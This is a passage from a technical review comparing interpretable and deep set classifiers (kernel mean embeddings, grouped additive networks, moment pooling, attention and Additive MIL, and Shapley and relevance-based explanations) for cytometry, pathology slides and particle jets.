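| Exact embeddings | 93.5% | 94.0% |
| Random features | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Random features selected to match the labels | 92.0% | 93.6% |

The Gaussian level-2 kernel did better with all seven ways of building the embedding, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The gain is small, removing about one error in thirteen with exact embeddings. Deep Sets, which also has a nonlinear readout, averaged 92.7%, below the exact kernel method with a linear level-2 kernel.

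None of the data sets came from cytometry. Twenty consisted of images from a single collection and thirteen of bird recordings. The largest set had 189 elements, and the gain could be much larger or smaller for tubes with 100,000 cells.

The synthetic benchmark in the same work does not fill this gap. Apart from noise, its labels depend on whether the average of x₁ + 0.35·tanh(x₂) exceeds a threshold. This rule is nonlinear in the elements but linear in the distribution, so an additive classifier is sufficient. Muandet and colleagues used synthetic classes that differed in both their means and their covariances, and found that the choice of embedding kernel tended to affect accuracy more than that of the level-2 kernel.

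The second kernel would be easy to try on cytometry data. Wang and colleagues apply it directly to the averaged random features, so anyone with CKME's 2,000 averages for each sample could train a linear SVM and a Gaussian SVM on them and compare the two. If the Gaussian SVM did no better, that would be some evidence that the additive scores miss little.

### Groups chosen by the user

A Gaussian level-2 kernel lets any part of the sample affect the influence of any other part. *Graph Mixing Additive Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025) instead confines such interactions to groups that the user chooses. The data are clinical time series. Each element contains all of one patient's measurements for one kind of blood test or vital sign, and the sample is the patient's whole collection of elements.

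The user divides the elements into groups S₁, …, S_m, and the model adds up one number per group:

f(X) = Φ₁(S₁) + … + Φ_m(S_m).

For a single-element group, Φ is a score that depends only on that element, and for larger groups it is a small Deep Sets network.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove with an exclusive-or example that grouping allows the model to represent more. Take two elements that each have a value of 0 or 1, and let the label be positive when exactly one of them is 1. If the elements are in separate groups, let a be the score for the value 0 and b the score for 1. A threshold τ would have to satisfy

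2a < τ, 2b < τ and a + b > τ.

Adding the first two inequalities and dividing by 2 gives a + b < τ, which contradicts the third. If the two elements share a group, the network can add their values and apply g(s) = s(2 − s), which gives 0, 1 and 0 for sums of 0, 1 and 2, as required.

The proof uses the same scores for both elements, although the model allows each single-element group its own network. Separate networks lead to the same contradiction because, as in the example with A and B cells, the scores of the two positive cases add up to the same total as those of the two negative cases.

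The proof is less convincing support for the stronger claim that the grouped model is "strictly more expressive", because the grouped model would also have to represent everything the ungrouped model can. Elements within a group share one encoder, and the group's network ignores their order. Unless the encoder also receives the type of test as an input, the group can't compute even x₁ − x₂, which two separate networks can. The settings for the mortality experiment include embeddings of laboratory-test identifiers, which would supply the test type.

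### What the groups leave readable

An element in a group by itself has an exact contribution to the prediction. For example, a doctor can read how much a patient's creatinine series added to the predicted risk if creatinine has its own group. But if CRP and calprotectin, two markers of inflammation, share a group, the doctor can read only their total contribution, because the model has no exact way to divide it between them.

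Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also divide the contribution of a single series among its measurements. Measurement j receives

c(j) = Σ_w ρ(t_w − t_j)·ψ(x_w),

where ψ is a learned function of a measured value, ρ is a learned weight for the time between two measurements, and w runs over all measurements in the series. These amounts add up exactly to the contribution of the series, but each one includes the values of other measurements.

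Suppose two measurements have ψ = 1 and ψ = 3, and ρ is 1 for a measurement with itself and 0.5 between the two. The formula gives them 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. Crediting each measurement with everything its own value adds would instead give 1.5 and 4.5. Both pairs add up to 6, so the contribution of the whole series is unambiguous, but the contribution of one measurement depends on how the modeller divides the sum.

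In cytometry, the analyst would first have to define the groups with gates or clusters, because cells, unlike blood tests, have no names and are identified only by their marker values. If the analyst put the A and B cells in one group and the model scored all other cells individually, the model could represent the exclusive-or rule and still give exact contributions for every cell outside that group.

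### Did the grouping improve accuracy?

The main test of Graph Mixing Additive Networks was to predict deaths in hospital from 36 signals recorded during a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. The data covered 11,988 patients. The model grouped seven respiratory signals together and kept the other 29 signals separate. Its area under the ROC curve was 76.6 out of 100, compared with 72.5 for the best of nine baselines.

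Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report no score for the same model without the respiratory group, so the advantage over the baselines may come from the additive part, the group, or both. The full model, which was additive for 29 of its 36 signals, beat nine less interpretable models on this task.

*SUPERMAN* (Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the method, does compare grouped and ungrouped versions, but on a different task. The model had to predict Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, from blood and stool tests that Danish patients had taken before their diagnosis. The data included 8,567 patients, the same number of controls, and 17 kinds of test. The paper measures performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score about 50 here. The figures are means and standard deviations over three training runs.

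| How the 17 tests were grouped | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|
| Every test separate | 79.7 ± 1.0 |
| Seven physiological groups | 83.9 ± 0.3 |
| Mostly pairs | 81.5 ± 1.3 |
| Standard diagnostic panels | 79.1 ± 3.4 |
| Groups derived from the data | 79.0 ± 7.8 |
| Broad categories | 75.2 ± 2.3 |

The best baseline, a black-box recurrent network, scored 83.4. The ungrouped model, which is additive over the tests, scored 3.7 points lower, and the best grouping closed the gap. This is fairly direct evidence that interactions between tests matter for this prediction.

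The improvement made the model harder to interpret. In the best version, only platelets, haemoglobin and iron had their own groups, so the other 14 of the 17 tests had no individual contribution. Grouping also did not always improve accuracy. Three of the five groupings scored lower than no grouping, although two of those three differences are well within the variation between runs.

Broad categories did worst, perhaps because tests in a group share an encoder. An ablation is consistent with this. When Bechler-Speicher and colleagues kept the best grouping but replaced the Deep Sets step within each group with a plain mean, the measure fell by about 20%. Separating all the tests lowered it by only about 5%. This may be because the ungrouped model still has a different network for each test, which makes up for much of the lost interaction.

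### Moment pooling for particle jets

Particle physicists have tried to make the encoder small enough for a person to understand, while keeping a nonlinear readout. Their sets are jets, the narrow sprays of particles that emerge from high-energy collisions. A common task is to tell whether a quark or a gluon started the jet.

An Energy Flow Network is a version of Deep Sets for this purpose. It computes

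F( Σᵢ zᵢ Φ(xᵢ) ),

where xᵢ is the direction of particle i, zᵢ is its share of the jet's energy, Φ is the encoder and F is the readout. Because the shares add up to 1, the pooling is a weighted mean. The encoder returns L numbers for each particle, and for good accuracy L may have to be 100 or more. A physicist would then have to look at 100 functions and work out how they combine.

Gambhir, Osathapan and Thaler (2024), in *Moments of Clarity*, reduce L by reusing each function. Their moment pooling averages not only the encoder's outputs but also the products of up to k of them. With one output Φ and k = 4, the readout receives the weighted averages of Φ, Φ², Φ³ and Φ⁴. With two outputs and k = 2, it receives the averages of Φ₁, Φ₂, Φ₁², Φ₁Φ₂ and Φ₂², from which it can compute variances and the covariance. The number of inputs to the readout, which they call the effective latent dimension,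 is

L_eff = (L + k)! / (L!·k!),

including one constant. For L = 1 and k = 4 it is 5, and for L = 16 and k = 4 it is 4,845.

Moment pooling restricts an Energy Flow Network to encoders made from a few functions and their products. It does not extend what such networks can represent, because an ordinary one with L_eff encoder outputs could learn all these products. Some information does not fit the restriction, such as the average position of a jet, which consists of two independent numbers. A single function Φ with k = 2 also produces two averages, those of Φ and Φ², but they are not independent because the average of Φ² can never be smaller than the square of the average of Φ.

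### A readable encoder with an unreadable readout

Gambhir and colleagues trained their networks on a million simulated jets. With a single encoder output, the area under the ROC curve rose steadily as k increased (second column).

| Highest power k | Learned encoder, network readout | Formula as encoder, network readout | Formulas for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.730 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.802 | 0.784 | 0.780 |
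| 3 | 0.831 | 0.816 | 0.781 |
| 4 | 0.841 | 0.821 | 0.793 |

An ordinary network needed four encoder outputs to reach 0.843. At larger sizes, 16 outputs with k = 4 gave 0.887, slightly more than the 0.879 that an ordinary network reached with 128 outputs.

The first row also suggests how well addition alone works for jets. A network with L = 1 and k = 1 has only one pooled score, so it includes every additive classifier whose particle scores are proportional to energy. It reached 0.743, compared with 0.879 for the network with 128 outputs. Training may not have found the best single score, and scores that depend on energy in some other way might do better. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that a single average discards much of the useful information in a jet.

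With L = 1, the whole encoder is one function of a particle's position, so Gambhir and colleagues could plot it. In the best network with k = 4, it depended almost entirely on the distance r from the centre of the jet, and a simple formula fitted it very well:

Φ(r) = c₁ + c₂·log(c₃ + r), with c₁ = −3.584, c₂ = −0.847 and c₃ = 0.005.

The logarithm magnifies differences near the centre. Moving a particle from r = 0 to r = 0.01 changes Φ as much as moving it from r = 0.1 to r = 0.31. The weighted averages of Φ and its powers are called "log angularities", after the jet angularities that physicists already use, which average a power of r. Setting the constant c₃ to zero lowered the result from 0.821 to 0.799. Its value is roughly the size at which physicists expect the strong force to become too strong for their usual approximations, so the network may have learned a real physical scale.

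Gambhir and colleagues report that the result drops from 0.841 to 0.821 when the formula replaces the learned encoder, so the formula captures most, but not all, of what the encoder does. They nevertheless describe the two as equivalent for k = 4.

The readout was harder to put into a formula. A weighted squared distance between the jet's cumulants (its mean, its variance and two higher-order cumulants) and a fixed reference point gave 0.793 with k = 4. More complicated polynomials and ratios of polynomials did not help much. A physicist can therefore read exactly what the network measures about each particle, but the best way of combining the four averages is still a network with about 21,000 parameters.

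The encoder was readable only when it had a single output (L = 1). With two outputs, the learned functions were less symmetric, and formulas for them did no better than the single logarithm.

### Which tasks compress

This approach suits quark and gluon jets, for which accuracy depended on the number of pooled averages and hardly at all on whether these came from many functions or from the powers of a few. When Gambhir and colleagues tried to recognise jets from top quarks, higher moments still tended to improve accuracy at a fixed number of functions L. But at a fixed number of averages, accuracy tended to fall as the highest moment order k rose. They conclude that this task requires many independent functions, so a readable encoder would reduce accuracy more there.

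*All is More* (Gonçalves, 2025) applied moment pooling to a third task, distinguishing simulated jets produced in proton collisions from those produced in lead collisions. Jets from lead collisions pass through a hot plasma of quarks and gluons that can alter them. Moment pooling used a much smaller encoder to match the accuracy of an ordinary Energy Flow Network with 126 encoder outputs. The best models, which scored about 0.83, also received hand-designed quantities, including some that multiply the energies and distances of several particles. Whether a smaller encoder is enough seems to need testing on each task, and the results for jets may not carry over to cytometry.

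### A readable encoder does not give additive contributions

Suppose a cytometry model has one encoder output Φ, which a biologist understands completely, and its readout computes the variance of Φ from the averages of Φ and Φ². Replacing a cell with Φ = 1 by a cell with Φ = 2 changes the output by about

(1/n)·[ (2 − m)² − (1 − m)² ],

where m is the sample's average of Φ. With 1,000 cells, the change is +0.003 if m = 0 and −0.001 if m = 2, so its direction again depends on the patient.

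In this example, the biologist needs only one extra number, m, to work out the effect of any cell. With four averages and a neural network as the readout, she needs all four averages and the network's slopes at that point. For the jets, r is the distance from a centre that depends on all the particles, so even the encoding of one particle depends on the others.

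## Attention weights, additive contributions and after-the-fact explanations

In a network with a nonlinear readout, one cell's effect depends on the other cells in the tube, but a doctor will want to know which cells mattered for her patient's result. Some researchers read the network's pooling weights. Others change the network so that its output is an exact sum of one contribution per element, and others leave the network unchanged and probe it after training. Most tests of these methods come from pathology, where the elements are patches of a scanned slide, because a pathologist can mark the patches that contain tumour.

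### Attention pooling

Mean pooling gives every element the same weight. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, let the network learn the weights instead:

z = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ = exp( w·tanh(Vhᵢ) ) / Σⱼ exp( w·tanh(Vhⱼ) ).

Here hᵢ = φ(xᵢ) is the encoding of element i, V is a learned matrix and w is a learned vector. The network computes a raw attention score, w·tanh(Vhᵢ), from each element's own encoding, and the denominator makes the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The readout turns the pooled vector z into a prediction. This is simpler than self-attention because the whole sample has only one list of attention weights.

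Learned weights can give rare elements more influence than they would have in a simple average. Suppose 10 of 10,000 cells are leukaemic and their raw attention scores are 7 points higher than those of the other cells. Since e⁷ is about 1,097, the ten cells together get 52% of the total weight, compared with 0.1% under mean pooling.

In one experiment, Ilse and colleagues trained networks to tell which of 100 images of colon tissue contained epithelial cells, the type from which colon cancer develops. Each element was a small patch around one cell nucleus. Attention pooling classified 90% of the images correctly, compared with 86% for mean pooling of the encodings and 77% for a plain average of patch probabilities. In their example images, the patches with high weights matched the epithelial cells well, so they presented the weights as an explanation of the prediction.

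### What a large weight can mean

Suppose two cells have encodings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and attention weights 0.9 and 0.1, so that z = (0.9, 0.1). The readout is a weighted sum of the two numbers in z, and a positive output suggests illness.

| Readout weights | Contribution of cell 1 (attention 0.9) | Contribution of cell 2 (attention 0.1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | +1.8 | +0.1 | 1.9 |
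| (−2, 1) | −1.8 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +0.1 | 0.1 |

The attention weights are the same in all three rows. But the cell with 90% of the attention is strong evidence for illness in the first row and strong evidence against it in the second. In the third it has no effect, and the whole output comes from the other cell.

Javed and colleagues describe how, on real slides, a network may give a large weight to benign tissue that looks like cancer, because that tissue is useful evidence against cancer. A heat map of the weights then shows it in the same colour as a tumour. If the network chooses between benign, suspicious and malignant, a large weight also doesn't show which of the three diagnoses the tissue supports.

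With a linear readout, this is easy to fix. Multiplying each weight by the readout's value for that cell gives the signed contributions in the table. The networks of Ilse and colleagues have only one layer after pooling, so the fix would work for them, apart from the final conversion to a probability. With several nonlinear layers after pooling, the output can't be divided among the cells this way.

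The weights also add up to 1 in every sample, even in samples from healthy people, so some cells stand out unless the weights are all equal.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review by Innani, You and colleagues (2026), classifies attention weights as intrinsic explanations because the model computes them while making its prediction. It treats causal validity, or whether changing the highlighted part of the input changes the prediction, as a separate matter. Attention weights can fail that test even though they are part of the model's computation.

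### Attention on sets with known answers

*Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodriguez Martinez, 2022) measured how often attention finds the right elements. It used artificial sets built from random points, handwritten digits or real mass cytometry measurements of 27 markers in breast tumour cells. The cytometry sets mixed luminal cells, which had no bearing on the label, with two groups of basal cells, B1 and B2. Each data set contained 1,000 sets of 250 elements, and the networks were given labels only for whole sets.

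For every task, Haab and colleagues picked the five network configurations with the best validation accuracy and trained each one 100 times from different random starting points. They then computed the chance that a random relevant cell in a positive set gets a larger weight than a random irrelevant one. Guessing would give 0.5, and they considered a result below 0.65 poor. The results for cytometry were:

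| A set is positive if it contains | Average result | Single networks with poor attention | Averages of 20 networks with poor attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 cells | 0.91 | 2.3% | 0% |
| Both B1 and B2 cells | 0.76 | 16.7% | 2.7% |
| Exactly one of B1 and B2 | 0.84 | 6.7% | 0% |

The last column averages the weights of 20 networks with different configurations.

Attention usually found the relevant cells, but a user can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its attention failed. On the random points, with a single relevant type, every network from the five configurations reached 100% validation accuracy, but 18% had poor attention. These networks gave nearly equal weights to most elements, probably because relevant elements were so common in these sets that something close to a plain mean was enough to predict the label, leaving little training signal to improve the weights.

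Haab and colleagues conclude that attention is still useful for finding relevant elements, provided researchers average several networks and check the findings independently. They also found their results quite robust to changes in the make-up of the sets, except in extreme cases such as very rare populations, which include leukaemic cells that survive treatment.

On tumour slides, attention can find the right patches very well. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights with a pathologist's markings on CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph node slides, some of which contain breast cancer metastases. Ordinary attention pooling had an area under the precision–recall curve of 93 out of 100. TransMIL, a network with self-attention, scored only 28, although it classified the slides almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 99.9 out of 100. Self-attention mixes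 information from other patches into each patch's encoding, so a large weight on that encoding is weaker evidence about the patch itself.

### Additive MIL: score first, then add

An attention network normally pools the weighted encodings and then applies the readout ρ. Additive MIL, the design of Javed and colleagues, reverses the order of these two steps:

- ordinary attention: f(X) = ρ( Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ )
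- Additive MIL: f(X) = Σᵢ ρ( aᵢhᵢ )

Suppose two patches have the weighted encodings 1 and 2, and let ρ(t) = t². The ordinary network outputs (1 + 2)² = 9. Additive MIL outputs 1² + 2² = 5, with the patches contributing 1 and 4. The two outputs differ by the term 2·1·2 = 4, which depends on both patches. Additive MIL leaves this term out, so it doesn't have to divide it between them. If ρ is linear and has no constant term, the two formulas are identical.

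On one kidney slide that contained two subtypes of cancer, the contributions to each diagnosis correctly matched each region to its subtype. They also helped explain errors. In one case, the model predicted the wrong subtype because it classified adrenal gland tissue, which was rare in the data, as a type of kidney cancer. In several others, it classified germinal centres, which are normal structures in lymph nodes, as metastases.

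Javed and colleagues applied the change to three kinds of model and tested them on CAMELYON16 and on lung and kidney cancer subtyping. The table gives the area under the ROC curve before and after the change.

| Model | CAMELYON16 | Lung cancer | Kidney cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.707 → 0.687 | 0.925 → 0.924 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
| Attention pooling | 0.750 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.941 | 0.978 → 0.983 |
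| TransMIL | 0.775 → 0.844 | 0.932 → 0.934 | 0.983 → 0.986 |

The result improved in five of the nine comparisons and fell slightly in the other four. Javed and colleagues suggest that the additive constraint may reduce overfitting. But they report no error bars, and both large gains are on CAMELYON16, which has only 129 test slides and on which the unmodified models did poorly.

Chraki and colleagues repeated the comparison with patch features from UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images. Ordinary attention pooling reached 98.7 on CAMELYON16 and Additive MIL 98.2. The figures were 97.6 and 94.6 for lung cancer subtypes, 95.3 and 93.7 for breast cancer subtypes, and 74.0 and 73.3 for predicting a mutation in the gene *TP53*. None of these gaps exceeds the standard deviation of Additive MIL's results. The additive constraint therefore seems to reduce performance little, if at all,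 on these tasks, but the large gains on CAMELYON16 did not reappear.

For the expert evaluation, a board-certified pathologist marked all the cancer on the CAMELYON16 test slides, where it often covers less than 1% of the tissue. Javed and colleagues compared these markings with two heat maps from the same trained model, one of attention weights and one of contributions. The contributions agreed better with the markings, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for attention weights. Using the same model makes the comparison fair, but neither map was very accurate. When Chraki and colleagues tested attention pooling and Additive MIL with the stronger features, both scored about 93 out of 100, so any advantage in locating tumours may disappear when the model is good enough.

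### Do the contributions depend on the other patches?

A patch's contribution depends on the other patches, because aᵢ has all the patches' attention scores in its denominator. Suppose a patch has the encoding 1 and the readout is ρ(t) = t − 0.3. If the only other patch has the same raw attention score, both weights are 0.5 and the first patch contributes 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. If a patch with a much higher attention score replaces the other one, the first patch's weight might fall to 0.1. Its contribution is then 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the same patch now counts against the diagnosis instead of for it.

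Additive MIL with attention is therefore not an additive set classifier in the sense used here, although its contributions sum exactly to the output. A biologist could not draw one map of scores that holds for every patient. The version based on TransMIL is further from the definition, because self-attention mixes information between patches before the model scores them.

Only the mean-pooling version qualifies, and only if every sample has the same number of patches. It scored 0.687 on CAMELYON16, far below the attention version's 0.846, but was only slightly worse on the two cancer subtyping tasks. This fits the fact that averaging dilutes rare elements, since the metastases in CAMELYON16 are usually tiny.

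An additive set classifier could still use learned weights. If the network computed a weight between 0 and 1 for each patch from that patch's encoding alone, with no shared denominator, and added up the weighted scores, each contribution would depend on only one patch. The weight would then be part of the patch's score.

### Variants for blood cells and point clouds

The Cell Scoring Neural Network, which diagnoses blood cancers from flow cytometry, has the same structure as CytoDx, but its cell model is deeper and its two stages are trained together. A multilayer network gives each cell a score s(x) between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the cell is cancerous. The model averages the scores into s̄, an estimate of the proportion of cancerous cells, and computes the probability of disease as σ(α + β·s̄). The log-odds are the mean of α + β·s(xᵢ) over the cells, so the model is an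 additive set classifier.

Limiting the scores to between 0 and 1 makes them easy to read, but β must then be large enough to offset the dilution of rare cells. If one cell in 10,000 is cancerous, β must be at least 10,000 for that cell to raise the log-odds by 1.

PointMIL (2025) applies multiple-instance learning to point clouds, treating each point of a scanned shape as an element. Many point-cloud networks encode each point together with its neighbours. With such an encoder, a point's score describes a small region of the surface rather than the point alone.

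### Removing elements and running the model again

In 2020, Zicheng Hu and colleagues used a post hoc method to explain a deep convolutional network that detects past cytomegalovirus infection from mass cytometry data. Their permutation-based method alters the cells in a sample and records how much the network's output changes. A decision tree then describes the cells with the largest effect. These were CD8 T cells with the marker CD94 and without CD27, a population that earlier studies had linked to the virus.

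Early and colleagues developed several methods that work with any set classifier F. The two simplest are

- Single: run the model on element i alone, φᵢ = F({xᵢ}).
- One Removed: delete element i and record the drop in the output, φᵢ = F(X) − F(X without xᵢ).

Single and One Removed can both mislead. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a tube contains any leukaemic cell and 0 otherwise, and a tube contains two leukaemic cells. Single gives each of them 1, but One Removed gives each of them 0 because the other cell keeps the output at 1.

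The lymphoma model from earlier, which outputs the gap between the proportions of kappa and lambda cells, causes the opposite problem. For the patient with 300 kappa, 100 lambda and 600 other cells, the output is 0.2 and the two methods give:

| | Single | One Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa cell | 1 | +0.0008 |
| Lambda cell | 1 | −0.0012 |
| Other cell | 0 | −0.0002 |

One Removed correctly shows that lambda cells count against lymphoma in this patient. Single can't distinguish them from kappa cells, since a tube with only one cell is completely unbalanced whichever type that cell is. Early and colleagues also propose averaging the two methods, but in a large sample the average behaves almost like Single, giving 0.5004 for a kappa cell and 0.4994 for a lambda cell.

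Single is more useful as a check for interactions. In a mean-pooled additive classifier, running the model on one cell returns that cell's score, so the average of the Single values equals the model's output before any final sigmoid. In the lymphoma example, the average is 0.4 but the output is 0.2, which proves that the model does more than average cell scores.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, take account of every possible context. Imagine that the elements of a sample join an empty set one at a time in a random order. An element's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins, over all orders:

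φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ F(S with xᵢ) − F(S) ],

where S runs over all subsets that lack xᵢ and |S| is the number of elements in S. The values always add up to F(X) minus the output for the empty set. In the tube with two leukaemic cells, whichever of them joins first raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2 and all other cells get 0.

Computing Shapley values exactly is impractical for most samples, since even 20 elements have more than a million subsets. KernelSHAP approximates the values by running the classifier on a limited number of subsets, then fitting a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which elements are present. The regression coefficients are the explanation. This additive model summarises the classifier's behaviour on one sample only, so every new sample needs a new regression.

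LIME and MILLI (by Early and colleagues) also fit such a regression, but they weight the subsets differently and do not aim to approximate Shapley values. KernelSHAP and LIME weight a subset by its size alone. MILLI first ranks the elements with the Single method and then uses the ranks to choose and weight subsets, because deleting a hundred irrelevant elements may change nothing, while deleting one important element may change the label. Across several data sets, Early and colleagues' methods identified the relevant elements up to 30% more accurately than existing interpretable models did. However, the computation MILLI requires grows with the square of the number of elements, which makes it impractical for a slide with 10,000 patches or a tube of cells.

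Javed and colleagues prove that Additive MIL's contributions are proportional to the Shapley values, which would make this computation unnecessary. The proof requires the attention weights to stay fixed when patches are added or removed, and the result fails if the model recomputes them. Suppose two patches have equal attention scores, ρ is linear, and the patches would output 4 and 0 on their own. Together they output 0.5·4 + 0.5·0 = 2, so their contributions are 2 and 0. Their Shapley values, taking the output for an empty slide as 0, are 3 and −1. The second patch's Shapley value is negative because adding it to the first lowers the output from 4 to 2. The same happens with plain mean pooling. For a plain sum of fixed scores, the contributions and the Shapley values are identical.

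### Relevance propagation

In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) object to additive models because they limit how elements can interact. For instance, a gene mutation may change the tumour, the tissue around it and healthy tissue further away, and a model may need to consider all three together. *xMIL* therefore keeps the flexible network and explains its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation.

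The method starts with the output score and works backwards through the layers. At each step it divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

rᵢ = Σⱼ ( qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ ) · rⱼ,

where qᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. Nothing is lost along the way, so the relevances of the elements add up to the output. For the two cells with attention weights 0.9 and 0.1, the method returns exactly the signed contributions in the earlier table, such as −1.8 and +0.1. One backward pass is enough for a whole slide.

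The method treats the weights in an attention layer as constants, so it leaves out any effect a cell has on the output by drawing weight away from other cells.

Hense and colleagues tested the explanations on sets of handwritten digits with three labelling rules:

- Four classes: the label depends on whether the set contains an 8, a 9, both or neither.
- Positive and negative: the set is positive if it contains more different digits from {4, 6, 8} than from {5, 7, 9}.
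- Adjacent pairs: the set is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4.

The explanation scores below measure how well each method ranked the digits that truly supported or opposed the label, with 1 as a perfect score.

| | Four classes | Positive and negative | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve: attention pooling | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Area under the ROC curve: Additive MIL | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
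| Explanation score: attention weights | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Explanation score: Additive MIL's contributions | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Explanation score: Single, for attention pooling | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Explanation score: relevance propagation, for attention pooling | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Explanation score: random numbers | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

These results support the objection. Additive MIL was least accurate where the meaning of a digit depends on the others, and its contributions were also worse explanations than those from relevance propagation. Chraki and colleagues later found a smaller gap on adjacent pairs, with 81 out of 100 for Additive MIL and 86 for attention pooling, so training details matter too. Hense and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that additive models ignore interactions, because Additive MIL's patches affect one another through the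 attention weights. This interaction is very limited, however, because it occurs only through the shared denominator, a single number for the whole set.

Nobody knows the true importance of every patch on a real slide, so Hense and colleagues deleted patches in order of their scores, most important first, and tracked the model's prediction. A faster fall, and so a smaller area under the prediction curve, means the scores describe the model better. For TransMIL's predictions of *TP53* mutations, the average area was 0.24 with relevance propagation, 0.64 with attention, 0.73 with Single and 0.94 with a random order. Relevance propagation had the lowest average in all eight combinations of model and task. The test used only slides the model had classified correctly and left out Additive MIL.

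One slide came from a head and neck tumour with a papillomavirus infection that the model missed. Relevance propagation showed evidence for the virus at the edge of the tumour and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. A pathologist found more immune cells at the edge, a known sign of the infection. The Single method scored every patch between 0.95 and 0.97, although the model's prediction for the whole slide was close to 0.

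### Training attention to show evidence against a prediction

CAR-MIL, the 2026 model by Chraki and colleagues, is designed to improve the attention weights during training. It uses two sets of weights, which share an encoder and readout. The ordinary set is trained to predict the right label. The counterfactual set is trained to stay close to the ordinary one while weakening the evidence for that label. Patches that gain weight in the counterfactual set should then be the ones that are evidence against the prediction.

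On the adjacent-pairs task, CAR-MIL's weights scored 85 out of 100 for ranking the digits for and against the label, compared with 62 for ordinary attention and 68 for Additive MIL's contributions. On the four-class task, the scores were 90, 53 and 77. Part of the gain arises because Chraki and colleagues treated the digits with the lowest ordinary attention weights as evidence against the label, which attention pooling is not trained to identify. When they counted only the evidence for the label, CAR-MIL and ordinary attention both scored 86.8 on the four-class task, but CAR-MIL was still ahead on adjacent pairs, by 86 to 77.

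CAR-MIL also scored 94 on classifying adjacent pairs, compared with 86 for ordinary attention, and was at least as accurate on most of the pathology tasks. It gives a pathologist two maps instead of one, but neither shows how much each patch added to the output.

### Testing whether a selected patch is unusual

*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a patch with high attention differs from normal tissue. The procedure finds the three most similar patches in a collection of normal slides and uses the most central of them as a reference. It then tests whether the distance between the high-attention patch and the reference is larger than random noise would explain.

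An ordinary test would be invalid because it would use the data twice, as the Bioconductor guide warned about CellCnn's p-values. Hashimoto and colleagues correct for this by computing the p-value only over hypothetical data that would have led to the same choices. In simulations with a very strict attention threshold, the uncorrected test produced far too many false positives, while the corrected test's false positive rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

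On CAMELYON16, the corrected test found a significant difference for 57% of the 1,962 high-attention patches from tumour slides and for 3.7% of the 297 from normal slides. With the Bonferroni correction, which is simpler and stricter, the figure for tumour slides was only 12%. The test slides came from a single medical centre, and only nine contained tumours, all with large metastases.

A small p-value means that the patch differs from its normal reference. The difference could come from an unusual stain rather than tumour, and the patch may not have influenced the prediction. The 5% error rate applies to each patch separately, so a slide with hundreds of tests can have many false positives.

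### What each kind of explanation guarantees

The table lists properties that follow from the formulas and hold for any data. The amounts refer to the model's score before any conversion to a probability, except for Single, which Early and colleagues apply to the probabilities.

| Explanation | Amounts add up or average to the output | Shows evidence for and against | Depends on one element alone |
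|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Additive MIL with attention | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean of separate element scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single | Only if the model is additive | No | Yes |
| One Removed | No | Yes | No |
| Exact Shapley values | Yes, apart from the output for an empty set | Yes | No |
| Relevance propagation | Yes | Yes | No |

Only a mean of separate element scores has all three properties. In tests by Javed and colleagues, this design was the least accurate on CAMELYON16, where the relevant patches are rare.

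## Accuracy in direct comparisons

The main evidence that an interpretable cytometry classifier can match a deep one comes from Shan and colleagues, who compared CKME with CytoDx, CellCnn and CytoSet on three public data sets. The first is the HVTN collection of 96 stimulated T-cell samples. The second has samples taken throughout pregnancy from 23 women, 11 of whom had preeclampsia, a complication that involves high blood pressure. The third covers 49 people, but only 43 were included in the task of distinguishing COVID-19 patients in intensive care from those on an ordinary ward.

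The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with standard deviations over five runs. The last row shows a linear classifier given only the average of each marker.

| | HVTN | Preeclampsia | COVID-19 | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CytoDx | 65.2 ± 1.9 | 56.2 ± 4.0 | 68.8 ± 3.2 | 10 to 30 |
| CellCnn | 81.9 ± 1.8 | 58.5 ± 3.3 | 75.9 ± 2.6 | 20,200 to 40,700 |
| CytoSet | 90.5 ± 2.2 | 62.9 ± 3.4 | 86.6 ± 1.8 | 80,000 to 330,200 |
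| CKME | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 63.5 ± 2.2 | 86.4 ± 1.9 | 2,000 |
| Marker averages | 64.2 ± 3.2 | 57.6 ± 4.2 | 83.1 ± 2.3 | About one per marker |

CKME and CytoSet are about equally accurate, differing by the equivalent of less than one sample on both HVTN and COVID-19. CellCnn trails them by about 9 points on HVTN and 10 points on COVID-19, and CytoDx trails by more on both.

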